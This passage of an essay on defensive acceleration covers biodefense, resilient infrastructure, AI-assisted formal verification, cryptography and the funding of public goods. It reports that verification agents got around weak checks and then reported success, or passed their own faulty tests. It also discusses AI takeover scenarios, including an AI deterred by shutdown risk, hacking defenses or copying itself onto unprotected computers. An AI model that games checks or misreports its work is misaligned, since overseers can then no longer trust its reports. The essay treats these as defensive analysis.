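Despite the cuts, the CDC's 2027 request includes Biothreat Radar, a program that would use metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. In December, a bipartisan group in Congress backed a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring, days after the United States lost its measles elimination status, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026). Britain is at an earlier stage. BIVDA's *UKHSA wastewater monitoring programme launched to catch pandemic threats* (2025) describes a £1.3 million investment to evaluate similar technology.

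### Cleaning the air

Filters trap particles that carry germs, and ultraviolet light kills the germs. Conventional germicidal lamps usually shine inside an appliance or above people's heads. Far-UVC uses shorter wavelengths that appear safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, so it can light a whole room while people are in it. Filters and both kinds of ultraviolet light work well in laboratories. The best real-world tests come from care homes for older people, who spend most of their time indoors and can die from infections that are usually minor.

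In the largest of these trials, run in England between 2021 and 2024, researchers randomly chose 47 care homes to use portable HEPA filters, which catch very fine particles, for one winter and 44 to go without. University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports that the filters made no difference to hospital admissions or to respiratory infections among the 1,158 residents who took part.

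CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* collects air scientists' objections. A home counted as compliant if it used the filters at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately calculated that the filters cleaned the air in a room only once or twice an hour, while the CDC recommends five times.

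As a rough calculation, suppose that drafts replace the air in a room once an hour and that a filter, when running, also cleans it once an hour. Running the filter continuously would halve the concentration of airborne germs, but running it a fifth of the time would reduce average exposure by only 10 percent. Enough continuous filtering to bring the total to five air changes an hour would cut exposure by 80 percent.

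The trial is therefore weak evidence that clean air doesn't prevent infections. Nobody measured the air in the English care homes, so it is impossible to tell whether it stayed dirty or the infections spread some other way. The trial does provide good evidence against relying on busy care staff to run noisy machines. However, two systematic reviews also found that portable filters did not reduce respiratory infections in private homes and offices.

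*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet appliances in four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and ran the appliances in one zone at a time, switching zones every six weeks for 110 weeks. Zones averaged 3.81 infections per six-week period with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off, a drop of 9 percent, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop of 50 percent, so it could easily have missed a small one. A later analysis, which they had not planned in advance, found 12.2 percent fewer infections per week. The appliances were only in common areas, so they did nothing about infections in bedrooms.

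If clean air cut transmission by only 9 percent, each person infected with the virus in the earlier example would infect an average of 2.73 others instead of 3. Masks and staying home would then have to prevent about 64 percent of the remaining transmission to stop the outbreak growing, instead of about a third. Infections in a care home are an imperfect guide to how much clean air cuts transmission, since staff and visitors keep bringing in infections from outside.

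Far-UVC lamps have produced the most striking result, but also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) compared twelve Danish care homes with 635 residents over six months. Ten homes had no lamps, one had them in common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than the homes without lamps. The home with more lamps had 31 percent fewer, with a range from 77 percent fewer to twice as many. If the lamps caused the difference, the home with more of them should have done at least as well. The homes were not assigned at random, and the one with the best result also cleaned its common rooms every day, which most of the others did not. The paper describes its findings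 as preliminary, and the affiliations it lists include the company that makes the lamps. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* sets out a better test, which randomly assigns parts of care homes to far-UVC or dummy lamps and compares infections over three years.

Few buildings have much of this equipment yet. The University of Bristol reports that HEPA filters are not widely used even in British care homes. Clean air might do better as part of the building, much as *An AI4Chemist's Perspective on Biosecurity* proposes when it compares ventilation, filtration and far-UVC to fireproofing. Residents would then not have to switch anything on, although the Danish researchers found a few of their lamps unplugged too.

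### Masks and vaccines

*The Four Pillars* proposes a stockpile of 40 million respirators for workers who keep power plants, water systems and hospitals running while everyone else stays home. At $50 each, they would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. A respirator with a protection factor of 100 lets through a hundredth of the particles its wearer would otherwise inhale. If it filters exhaled air equally well and both people in a conversation wear one, exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Real wearers would get less protection, because badly fitting masks leak and people take their masks off to eat.

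Vaccines protect people without their having to wear or switch on anything, but someone must first identify the pathogen and design the vaccine. Suppose that takes 40 days, or eight rounds of infection. At a reproduction number of 3, new cases per round would grow more than 6,000-fold if there were always enough people left to infect. At 0.9, they would fall by more than half. Clean air and masks therefore only need to hold a pandemic in check until a vaccine is ready.

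Buterin wants many places to be able to make the vaccine. An attacker then could not cut off the supply by disabling a few factories, and a government could not let people die by withholding it, as one does in Nielsen's example. Buterin sees progress on open-source vaccines but says the leading projects are still proprietary.

### Power, food and communications

Resilient infrastructure reduces the harm a successful attack causes, rather than blocking the attack as a wall or a filter would. Suppose a million homes depend on one electrical substation that would take ten days to repair after an attack. If every home can meet its basic needs for three days with solar panels, batteries and stored food, the attack causes seven days of hardship instead of ten. With ten days of reserves it causes almost none, even though the substation is just as badly damaged. The attacker could target the homes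 instead, but attacking a million homes takes far more effort than attacking one substation.

This matters most against an attacker who wants to force a government to give in, and does little against one who wants to seize the territory and would gain its solar panels too.

Satellite internet can keep a town online after someone cuts its cable, much as local solar power can keep the lights on when the grid fails. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, list Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, among the resilience technologies that Buterin favors. But one company runs the whole network and can refuse service, so Starlink meets Buterin's criterion of defense better than his criterion of decentralization. Solar power can have a similar weakness if thousands of systems get their software updates from one manufacturer, because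 someone who hacks that manufacturer might be able to switch them all off.

Food reserves are simpler than solar power and harder to disable. They would also help after a nuclear war, when smoke from burning cities might dim the sun and reduce both harvests and solar output.

Nobody can run a randomized trial of enemy attacks on a power grid, so the case for these measures rests more on reasoning than the case for biodefense does. Their clear advantage is that some of them are useful in peacetime. In the hawk-dove game, doves that spent resources on defense lost ground to undefended doves once the hawks were gone. Solar panels avoid this problem because they produce electricity every day, and Buterin points out that they help economic growth as well as resilience. Clean air would avoid it too if it prevented enough ordinary colds and flu, which is one reason the English result is disappointing.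 A stockpile of respirators does nothing until there is an emergency, and it is easy to cut from a budget.

### Turning defenses to attack

| Defense | Does somebody have to identify the threat first? | How could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | Partly, since it relies on familiar sequences | Public data could show whether anyone had noticed a release |
| Filters and far-UVC | No | Very little, beyond making a weapons laboratory safer to work in |
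| Respirators | No | They protect the people who handle or release a pathogen |
| Vaccines | Yes | A state could immunize its own people before attacking |
| Local power and food reserves | No | A country that can outlast a blockade has less to fear from starting a war |
| Satellite links | No | Armies can use them to steer drones |

Vaccines are the most troubling case because they can protect attackers, as armor protected hawks from one another in the hawk-dove game. A state with a secret vaccine could use a contagious weapon without fearing that it would spread back to its own people. Publishing the instructions for the vaccine removes that advantage, since everyone can then make it. But a laboratory that can make a vaccine from any published instructions also has some of the equipment and skills needed to make a virus, so spreading production widely is also risky.

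Buterin is more worried about defenses that depend on watching people. He wants more technology to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Wastewater monitoring is less intrusive because each sample mixes the waste of a whole city, but it can still detect a single person with measles. The Center for Health Security wants clear privacy rules as monitoring expands.

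### Attackers who know the defenses

Attackers can read about these defenses and plan around them. They could choose a virus that standard PCR tests do not look for, change the parts that existing vaccines target, or avoid the joins that reveal engineering. They could also make the virus spread for weeks before anyone feels ill. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI releases a dozen weapons that spread unnoticed and later triggers them with a chemical spray.

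Clean air is the best answer to this objection because it does not depend on which pathogen is spreading. A filter catches particles according to how they move through air, so it works as well against a dozen viruses as against one. *The Four Pillars* makes the same point about respirators, suggesting that a protection factor of 100 might block transmission between people even for pathogens nobody has thought of.

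The reply is sound but incomplete, because an attacker can also make the virus spread more easily. If its reproduction number were 6 instead of 3, the same clean air, masks and staying home would bring it down only to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing. An attacker could also use food, water or insects instead of the air. Buterin concedes that his argument does not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. He thinks that neither would give an attacker a sudden and complete victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. Barriers that work on any airborne pathogen still take away the easiest way to infect millions of people.

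### Which attackers would give up

Threats of retaliation may not deter a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible. The group might give up, though, if it expected defenses to keep its virus from spreading widely. If it attacked anyway, those defenses would limit the damage, provided the disease has to spread from person to person. They would do much less against a poison released in one crowded room.

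A state has more to lose and more ways to attack. Good biodefense makes biological weapons a worse choice for a state, but the state can use missiles or cyberattacks instead. A victim that detects signs of engineering might learn that somebody made the virus but not who, so the threat of retaliation could remain weak.

How well defenses deter an AI from attacking depends partly on how much it has to lose. Buterin argues that humans don't need to be able to win outright. If an AI already holds a powerful place in the world, a high chance of even partial failure could be enough to deter it, because an attack would risk everything it has. This fits the hawk-dove game, in which raising the attacker's losses from failure works about as well as making failure more likely. The argument is weaker for an AI with little to lose, such as one whose developers are about to shut it down. An AI also can't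 catch the disease it releases, so it lacks the fear of infection that restrains human attackers.

Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. The United States is some way from meeting the first condition, at least in biodefense, where Carmen Shaw, writing in Pandora Report (2026), describes Washington's approach as centralized and top-down. The second condition matters because an AI that could hack the filters, sensors and vaccine equipment would not need to design around them.

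Even if all three conditions held, they would only make killing people harder. In the scenario Buterin was responding to, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks anyone, and neither vaccines nor clean air would slow that construction.

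## Formal verification, cryptography and decentralized security

Buterin's second condition was that an AI must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once. Sensors, vaccine equipment and power systems run on software, and the usual way to secure software is to look for flaws and fix them one at a time. That leaves users exposed to any flaw an attacker finds first. Buterin thinks formal verification, among other technologies, could do much better. It uses a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that a program meets a written specification. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones nobody has discovered.

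### How a proof rules out an attack

Suppose a program stores ten temperatures in positions 0 to 9. A user sends a position, and the program returns the temperature stored there. The computer keeps other data next to the list, perhaps including a password. If a user asks for position 12 and the program reads it without checking that it is in the list, it may return part of the password.

The programmer starts by specifying that, for any number a user sends, the program returns either the temperature at that position or an error, and never reads memory outside the list. She then writes a bounds check that returns the entry if the number is less than 10 and an error otherwise. The check looks right, and it would pass a test on every number from 0 to 1,000.

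The proof has to cover two cases. If the number is 10 or more, the program returns an error and reads nothing, so the specification holds. If the number is less than 10, the program reads the list, so the proof must show that the number is between 0 and 9. But nothing guarantees that it is at least 0, and a user could send −1. The proof fails at this step, which shows the programmer where the bug is. Once the programmer changes the check to "at least 0 and less than 10", the proof goes through.

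A single unit of memory in a modern computer can hold any one of about 18 billion billion whole numbers. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years, but the proof covers them all in a few lines. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each line follows from the ones before it.

Formal verification suits d/acc well. A program proven safe from a kind of attack is safe from it however clever the attacker is, and anyone can run the proof checker, so users don't have to trust the programmer or a central authority.

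### What the proof leaves open

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. A program that answered every request with an error would meet the specification above but be useless. If the list held patients' temperatures, a program proven correct could still show one patient's temperature to another, because the specification doesn't restrict who can request it.

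Real specifications can have similar gaps. *Who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, examines a verified compression program. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. A program that never made a file smaller would also satisfy that theorem. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, which human experts often have to check.

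A proof also describes an idealized machine. Real chips have faults and can leak secrets through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its running time or power use. A verified program can still leak information through its running time unless the specification covers timing. A proof also cannot stop a user from giving a password to a stranger, and proving that a program implements an encryption method correctly does not show that the method is hard to break.

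The checker could also be wrong. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) considers this risk very small because a checker is a short program that has itself been verified. But a soundness bug has since been found in Lean, a popular checker. Such a bug could let it accept a proof of a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still considers Lean proofs an important signal, but recommends several tests before relying on AI-written ones.

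### Proofs become cheap

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the work of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory.

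Language models are well suited to this work. Kleppmann points out that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Progress has been fast. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) mentions a 2025 experiment in which language models proved 38 percent of a sample of theorems about a file system. The paper itself describes how AI, guided by a user, wrote a single large proof about a compiler.

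By July, AI agents had written and verified a collection of security software, including encryption and the protocols that secure internet connections, according to *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). The checker confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the code. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labor than comparable verification by hand. With the same saving, the million-line program would still need roughly 60 to 115 person-years. The saving might not carry over, because for most of the software the agents proved only that it would run without certain errors, not that it did everything it should.

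*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a more ambitious target, a 1.6-million-line proof about xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. People do not need to read most of the proof, because one theorem at the top covers the whole system and the checker rejects the proof if agents describe two parts of the system in conflicting ways, but somebody still has to check that the top theorem is the right one.

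The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem, announced in October in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). It started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. Where these tests had found no crash, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that no input could cause one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds in data, across 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks.

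OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4. That comparison overstates what the newer project achieved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a library will not crash or misuse memory when it receives less than 64 megabytes of data through one of the chosen entry points. Claude did prove a stronger result for a compression program in the Linux kernel, which is that it follows the published standard.

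The proofs also describe compiled programs running on a model of a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor, so they run compiled code that the proofs don't cover. But Claude also wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs it found along the way, and a fix to a library's source code helps on any processor. In the short run, these fixes may protect more people than the proofs do.

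*Pre-QED* (2026) builds on the published proofs and addresses how to specify a program's environment, meaning everything around the program that a proof has to make assumptions about. Specifying is increasingly the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and model of the system.

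It also moves to supervising the agents. When the checks were weak, Philipp's agent tried to get around them and then reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, that built verified programs to check other software's answers. In several cases an agent's own tests passed despite serious errors, which independent review and testing found. One agent discovered that a test it had written to compare files was comparing none, because the file names were wrong. The paper concludes about agents that "only checks they cannot influence are evidence".

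Formal verification is decentralized in that anyone can check a proof, but still depends on a small group of experts to judge whether it proves the right thing.

### Encryption and its setbacks in 2026

Encryption may be the most defense-dominant technology. A computer can encrypt a message with a 128-bit key in a tiny fraction of a second. An attacker trying a trillion keys per second would need more than 10 billion billion years to try them all, and adding one more bit would double that time.

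These figures assume that there is no shortcut. A shortcut that effectively cut the key from 128 bits to 64 would let the same attacker finish in about seven months. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists for the encryption people actually use. Cryptographers trust a method because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, and AI systems are now trying too.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. Green notes in Cryptography Engineering that it takes only a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and confirm it works. Anthropic also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.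 Neither result affected any system in use.

Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods that should resist quantum computers. AI can expose weak methods before anyone depends on them. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI breaks all the hard problems on which these methods rest.

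HAWK fits Green's argument because nobody was using it, but the next setback fits less well. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards can therefore serve as a replacement, which is much better than having to invent one.

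But people still have to install it. The two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Few organizations have as many engineers, so a hospital or a water company will probably take longer. New encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody copied while they were encrypted with the weaker kind.

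The announcement is awkward for d/acc in another way. Two companies found the weaknesses with models that nobody outside can use, consulted one government about what to disclose and when, and are keeping their methods secret. That was probably responsible, but for now everybody else's security depends on those three parties being trustworthy, and Buterin wants technology to remove that kind of dependence. The companies themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

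### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is color-blind and has two balls that look the same to him. Anna wants to convince him that they are different colors without telling him which is which. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which color.

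Software can do the same with numbers. A website could confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning her name or date of birth. Buterin reports that some government identity systems and social media already use such proofs. In his story about the virus in 2042, these proofs let thousands of people share readings from their air testers with little risk that somebody could use the data to track them.

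Zero-knowledge proofs are useful for defense because a service can't lose data it never had. They also weaken one of the excuses for central power, that somebody has to hold everyone's records to check them. But they run on complicated software that can have bugs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) uses automated testing to look for gaps in systems that produce zero-knowledge proofs about whole programs.

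### Spreading out keys and servers

If a single key controls a bank account, a server or a weapon, whoever steals the key has control. Cryptography makes it possible to require several keys instead. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each key has a 10 percent chance each year of being copied by a thief and a separate 10 percent chance of being lost by its owner, and what happens to one key does not affect the others.

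| Keys needed | Chance that a thief gets control | Chance that the owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring two keys of three makes both theft and lockout less likely. Requiring all three protects very well against theft, but one lost key then locks everybody out. Some systems are meant to stop when one approval is missing. Under Buterin's plan for pausing AI, large-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week, so any one of them could stop it.

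The figures depend on the keys being independent. If all three are on devices that run the same software, a single flaw could expose all of them, and the second and third keys would add almost no security.

Spreading data across many servers protects it by making theft less profitable. Suppose a company stores a million customer records together, each worth $1 to a thief, and breaking in costs $100,000. The thief makes $900,000. If the same records are split across 1,000 small servers, each holding 1,000 records, breaking into one costs only $2,000 because small servers are easier targets. But the thief gets only $1,000 worth of records, and so loses $1,000 on each break-in.

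Decentralization makes an attacker pay separately for each target. This protects the servers only while break-ins are expensive, and AI is making them cheaper. If AI agents reduce the cost to $100 per server, the thief makes $900 on each server and $900,000 on all of them, as much as from the single company. People who run small servers are also less likely to have a security team.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

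In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) also quotes the letter's claim that AI lets defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years, and that acting quickly in this "defenders' window" could make the digital world much safer. Some of these companies sell the AI that defenders would use, which gives them a reason to stress both the danger and the remedy.

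Insurance Journal also reports that, in the same week, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By October, Anthropic was warning that AI could easily find and exploit bugs in most software and that standard defenses were no longer enough.

Defenders can use the same ability. The hundreds of bugs that Claude found during the project with Theorem had all escaped fuzz testing. But a longer list of known flaws is hard to interpret, because the share that attackers exploit can look reassuringly steady while the number they exploit rises. If attackers keep exploiting one in every 100 recorded flaws and AI doubles the number recorded, they exploit twice as many.

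Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). A flaw counts as "reported" once someone has sent a report to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. It counts as "acknowledged" once they reply, even if they haven't fixed it.

Anthropic notes that maintainers are receiving more security reports than they used to. A maintainer who receives 20 reports a week and can fix only five flaws falls behind by another 15 each week. An AI that is better at finding flaws makes this worse unless it also writes fixes that she can trust without much checking.

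Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate formal verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch each new flaw. Galois does formal verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for flaws that a proof can rule out. A maintainer who accepted one verified version of a program could stop dealing with a whole category of bug reports. But an AI-written rewrite of her code would take much more work to review and accept than a one-line fix.

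Anthropic expects language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzz testing did, but concedes that attackers could gain more in the short term. The events of 2026 cannot settle the question, because a difficult first year would be almost as consistent with a permanent advantage for attackers as with a temporary one.

### From a working defense to an installed one

A software fix protects people only after a maintainer accepts it, the makers of products that use the code include it, and the owners of those products install it and leave it switched on. If 80 percent of the remaining cases get through each of these four stages, only 41 percent end up protected. AI has mostly sped up the work done before a fix reaches the maintainer.

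Defenses can fail unnoticed even after they are deployed. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues Claude found in 25 projects included silently disabled protections, which users presumably believed were working. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests funding the verification of widely used programs of under 200,000 lines only if there are concrete plans to get the verified versions adopted. For larger programs, it suggests supporting quicker measures. Buterin would make the owners of hacked equipment liable for some of the damage, giving them a reason to install defenses.

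In the hawk-dove game, the chance that a dove keeps its prize depends on how good a defense is and how widely people have installed it. A perfect defense on 41 percent of computers gives a chance of 0.41. If attackers lose nothing when they fail, hawks then make up 9 percent of the population, and they disappear once the defense reaches half of all computers. Reaching half would be easier than protecting everyone.

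But hawks in the game meet doves at random, while hackers can search for computers that lack the defense. If searching takes almost no effort, they can ignore the protected half and earn as much from each attack as before. Aggression then stays profitable until unprotected computers are so rare, or hold so little of value, that they are not worth finding. An AI system trying to copy itself could use even computers that hold nothing valuable. If a defense reached 99 percent of a billion computers, ten million would still be available to such a system.

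## Funding defense before offense arrives

The owners of those last unprotected computers may be acting sensibly. A family that keeps an old router saves money, while much of the harm falls on strangers attacked through it. Many defenses also protect people who don't pay for them. An air filter in a classroom protects the children's grandparents, and a fix in a free software library protects millions of people who have never heard of the library.

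Economists call something a public good when it benefits many people at once and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. Markets tend to supply too little of these goods. Suppose that monitoring a city's sewage costs $5 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of a million residents, or twice what it costs. A resident who volunteers $5 pays for only a millionth of the program, and that share is worth a thousandth of a cent to her. She does better to let her neighbors pay, and if they all reason the same way, nobody funds the monitoring.

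Nielsen thinks d/acc leaves this problem open. Buterin's 2023 essay appealed mostly to people's values, and Nielsen wanted to know how the market itself should change, the way a carbon price changes it to protect the climate. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

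In his 2025 essay, Buterin favors paying for public goods directly. Companies usually make money by controlling something, and d/acc tries to avoid central points of control, so the more closely a project follows the program, the harder it may be to run as a business. Higher profits would reward vaccine makers but leave the vaccines proprietary, which he thinks reduces public trust. He also accepts two common complaints about public-goods funding, that governments have used it to justify heavy-handed planning and that the money often goes to insiders or to whatever sounds good.

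### Quadratic, retroactive and deep funding

Quadratic funding lets small donors decide where a large pool of matching money goes. The organizers take the square root of each donation to a project, add the roots together and square the sum to get the project's total funding. The pool pays whatever the donations don't cover.

| Donations to the project | Raised from donors | Total under the formula | Paid by the pool |
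|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| 4 people give $25 each | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

If the pool holds less than $10,200, the organizers can shrink every match in proportion.

In theory, the squaring leads donors who think only of themselves to give until the project reaches the size that is best for all of them. When 100 people have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them adds about a dollar to the total, so giving it is worthwhile even for a donor who gains only one cent from each dollar the project receives. A hundred such donors together gain a dollar from each of those dollars, so their combined gain equals the cost. This calculation leaves out the cost to whoever funds the matching pool.

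Quadratic funding also assumes that each donor is a different person. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts gets the same $9,900 match. Buterin lists other weaknesses that have appeared in practice. Funding rounds turn into popularity contests, and projects spend a lot of effort campaigning. The rounds also have a serious flaw for cyber defense, because apps that people see every day do well while a library deep inside those apps, which one volunteer may maintain, gets nothing.

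Retroactive funding pays for projects after they have proved useful. Suppose a team needs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. If a funder credibly promises $6 million for success, the project is worth $1.2 million on average, and an investor may pay for it now. The funder only has to recognize which projects worked, not predict which ones will. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, leaves that judgment to a small group of experts. Buterin thinks this reduces the popularity problem but gives more weight to personal ties with the experts.

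Defense is hard to reward after the fact. When an air filter prevents an illness, nobody knows who would have fallen ill. A stockpile of respirators may go unused for 30 years and still have been a good purchase. A funder could reward measurable results such as cleaner air, but would have to decide in advance which results matter.

Deep funding is Buterin's own attempt to do better. He observes that people answer large questions badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much.

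Suppose a funder awards $100,000 to a secure messaging app. Jurors decide that the app's team deserves 40 percent of the credit and the two libraries the app relies on deserve the rest, with the first contributing three times as much as the second. The team gets $40,000, the first library $45,000 and the second $15,000. If a third of the first library's value comes from an older piece of code, $15,000 of its share passes to whoever maintains that code, who could be the volunteer whom quadratic funding missed.

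A large network of projects raises far more questions than jurors can answer, so each juror gets a small random sample. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates all the answers, and the result is the weighted mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This saves labor, but any prejudice the jurors share will probably carry over to the models. Deep funding also credits contributions to things that already exist, which makes it better at maintaining today's defenses than at finding a defense against something new.

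Buterin wants a method roughly as accurate and open as markets are for private goods, and hopes that crypto communities will test such methods before others adopt them. But these methods only divide up money that someone else has provided.

### Making owners pay for weak security

Liability raises money for defense differently, by making it expensive to go without. Most proposals would let victims sue an AI's users, the companies that offer it as a service, or its developers. Buterin prefers user liability because users decide what the AI does, but he accepts that some are too poor or too anonymous to pay for a catastrophe, so he considers it reasonable to hold service providers and developers liable too. He also makes a less familiar proposal, to hold owners or operators liable for equipment that an AI hacks and takes over while causing catastrophic harm.

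A hypothetical hospital could secure its computers for $50,000 a year. Without protection, there is a 1 percent chance each year that an AI takes them over, costing the hospital $1 million and everyone else $20 million. The hospital's own expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the protection, even though society's expected loss is $210,000. If the law makes the hospital pay a quarter of the harm to others, its expected loss rises to $60,000, and buying the protection becomes worthwhile for the hospital.

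No central planner has to choose the hospital's software, which suits d/acc. Buterin also prefers liability to rules that can quickly go out of date. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. If the harm in the example were $20 billion, the hospital would go bankrupt long before paying a quarter of it, so most of the potential liability would not affect its decisions. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer would have a reason to inspect the computers. Buterin acknowledges that militaries would largely escape liability, and he considers them the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. The rule could also push small organizations to move everything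 to a few giant cloud companies that can afford good lawyers and security teams, which would weaken the decentralization that d/acc is meant to promote.

### What funders have committed

OpenAI made the largest recent commitment to cyber defense. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the program will first help American water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The separate OpenAI Foundation is funding what Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, calls AI resilience. He wants to put significant money into organizations that can't afford good cyber defenses. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the British government is paying for a new AI biosecurity laboratory.

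| Program | Commitment | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber defense program | $1 billion | Subsidized AI tools, training and support | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | More than $130 million, not yet final in June 2026 | Grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Zaremba |
| British AI biosecurity laboratory | £100 million | Government money | Stan |
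| OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the laboratory | Up to £200 million | Credits and access to models | Stan |

In March, the OpenAI Foundation described early investments toward a $25 billion commitment. That figure often appears beside the smaller ones above, but it covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience, and the foundation has not said how it will divide the money. Some of its medical grants rest on the same reasoning as d/acc. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces $125 million for scientific datasets and argues that some very valuable ones may never be created because no single institution has enough incentive.

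Spending on AI itself is far larger. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion in 2026, largely on data centers and equipment for AI, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter alone at over $210 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

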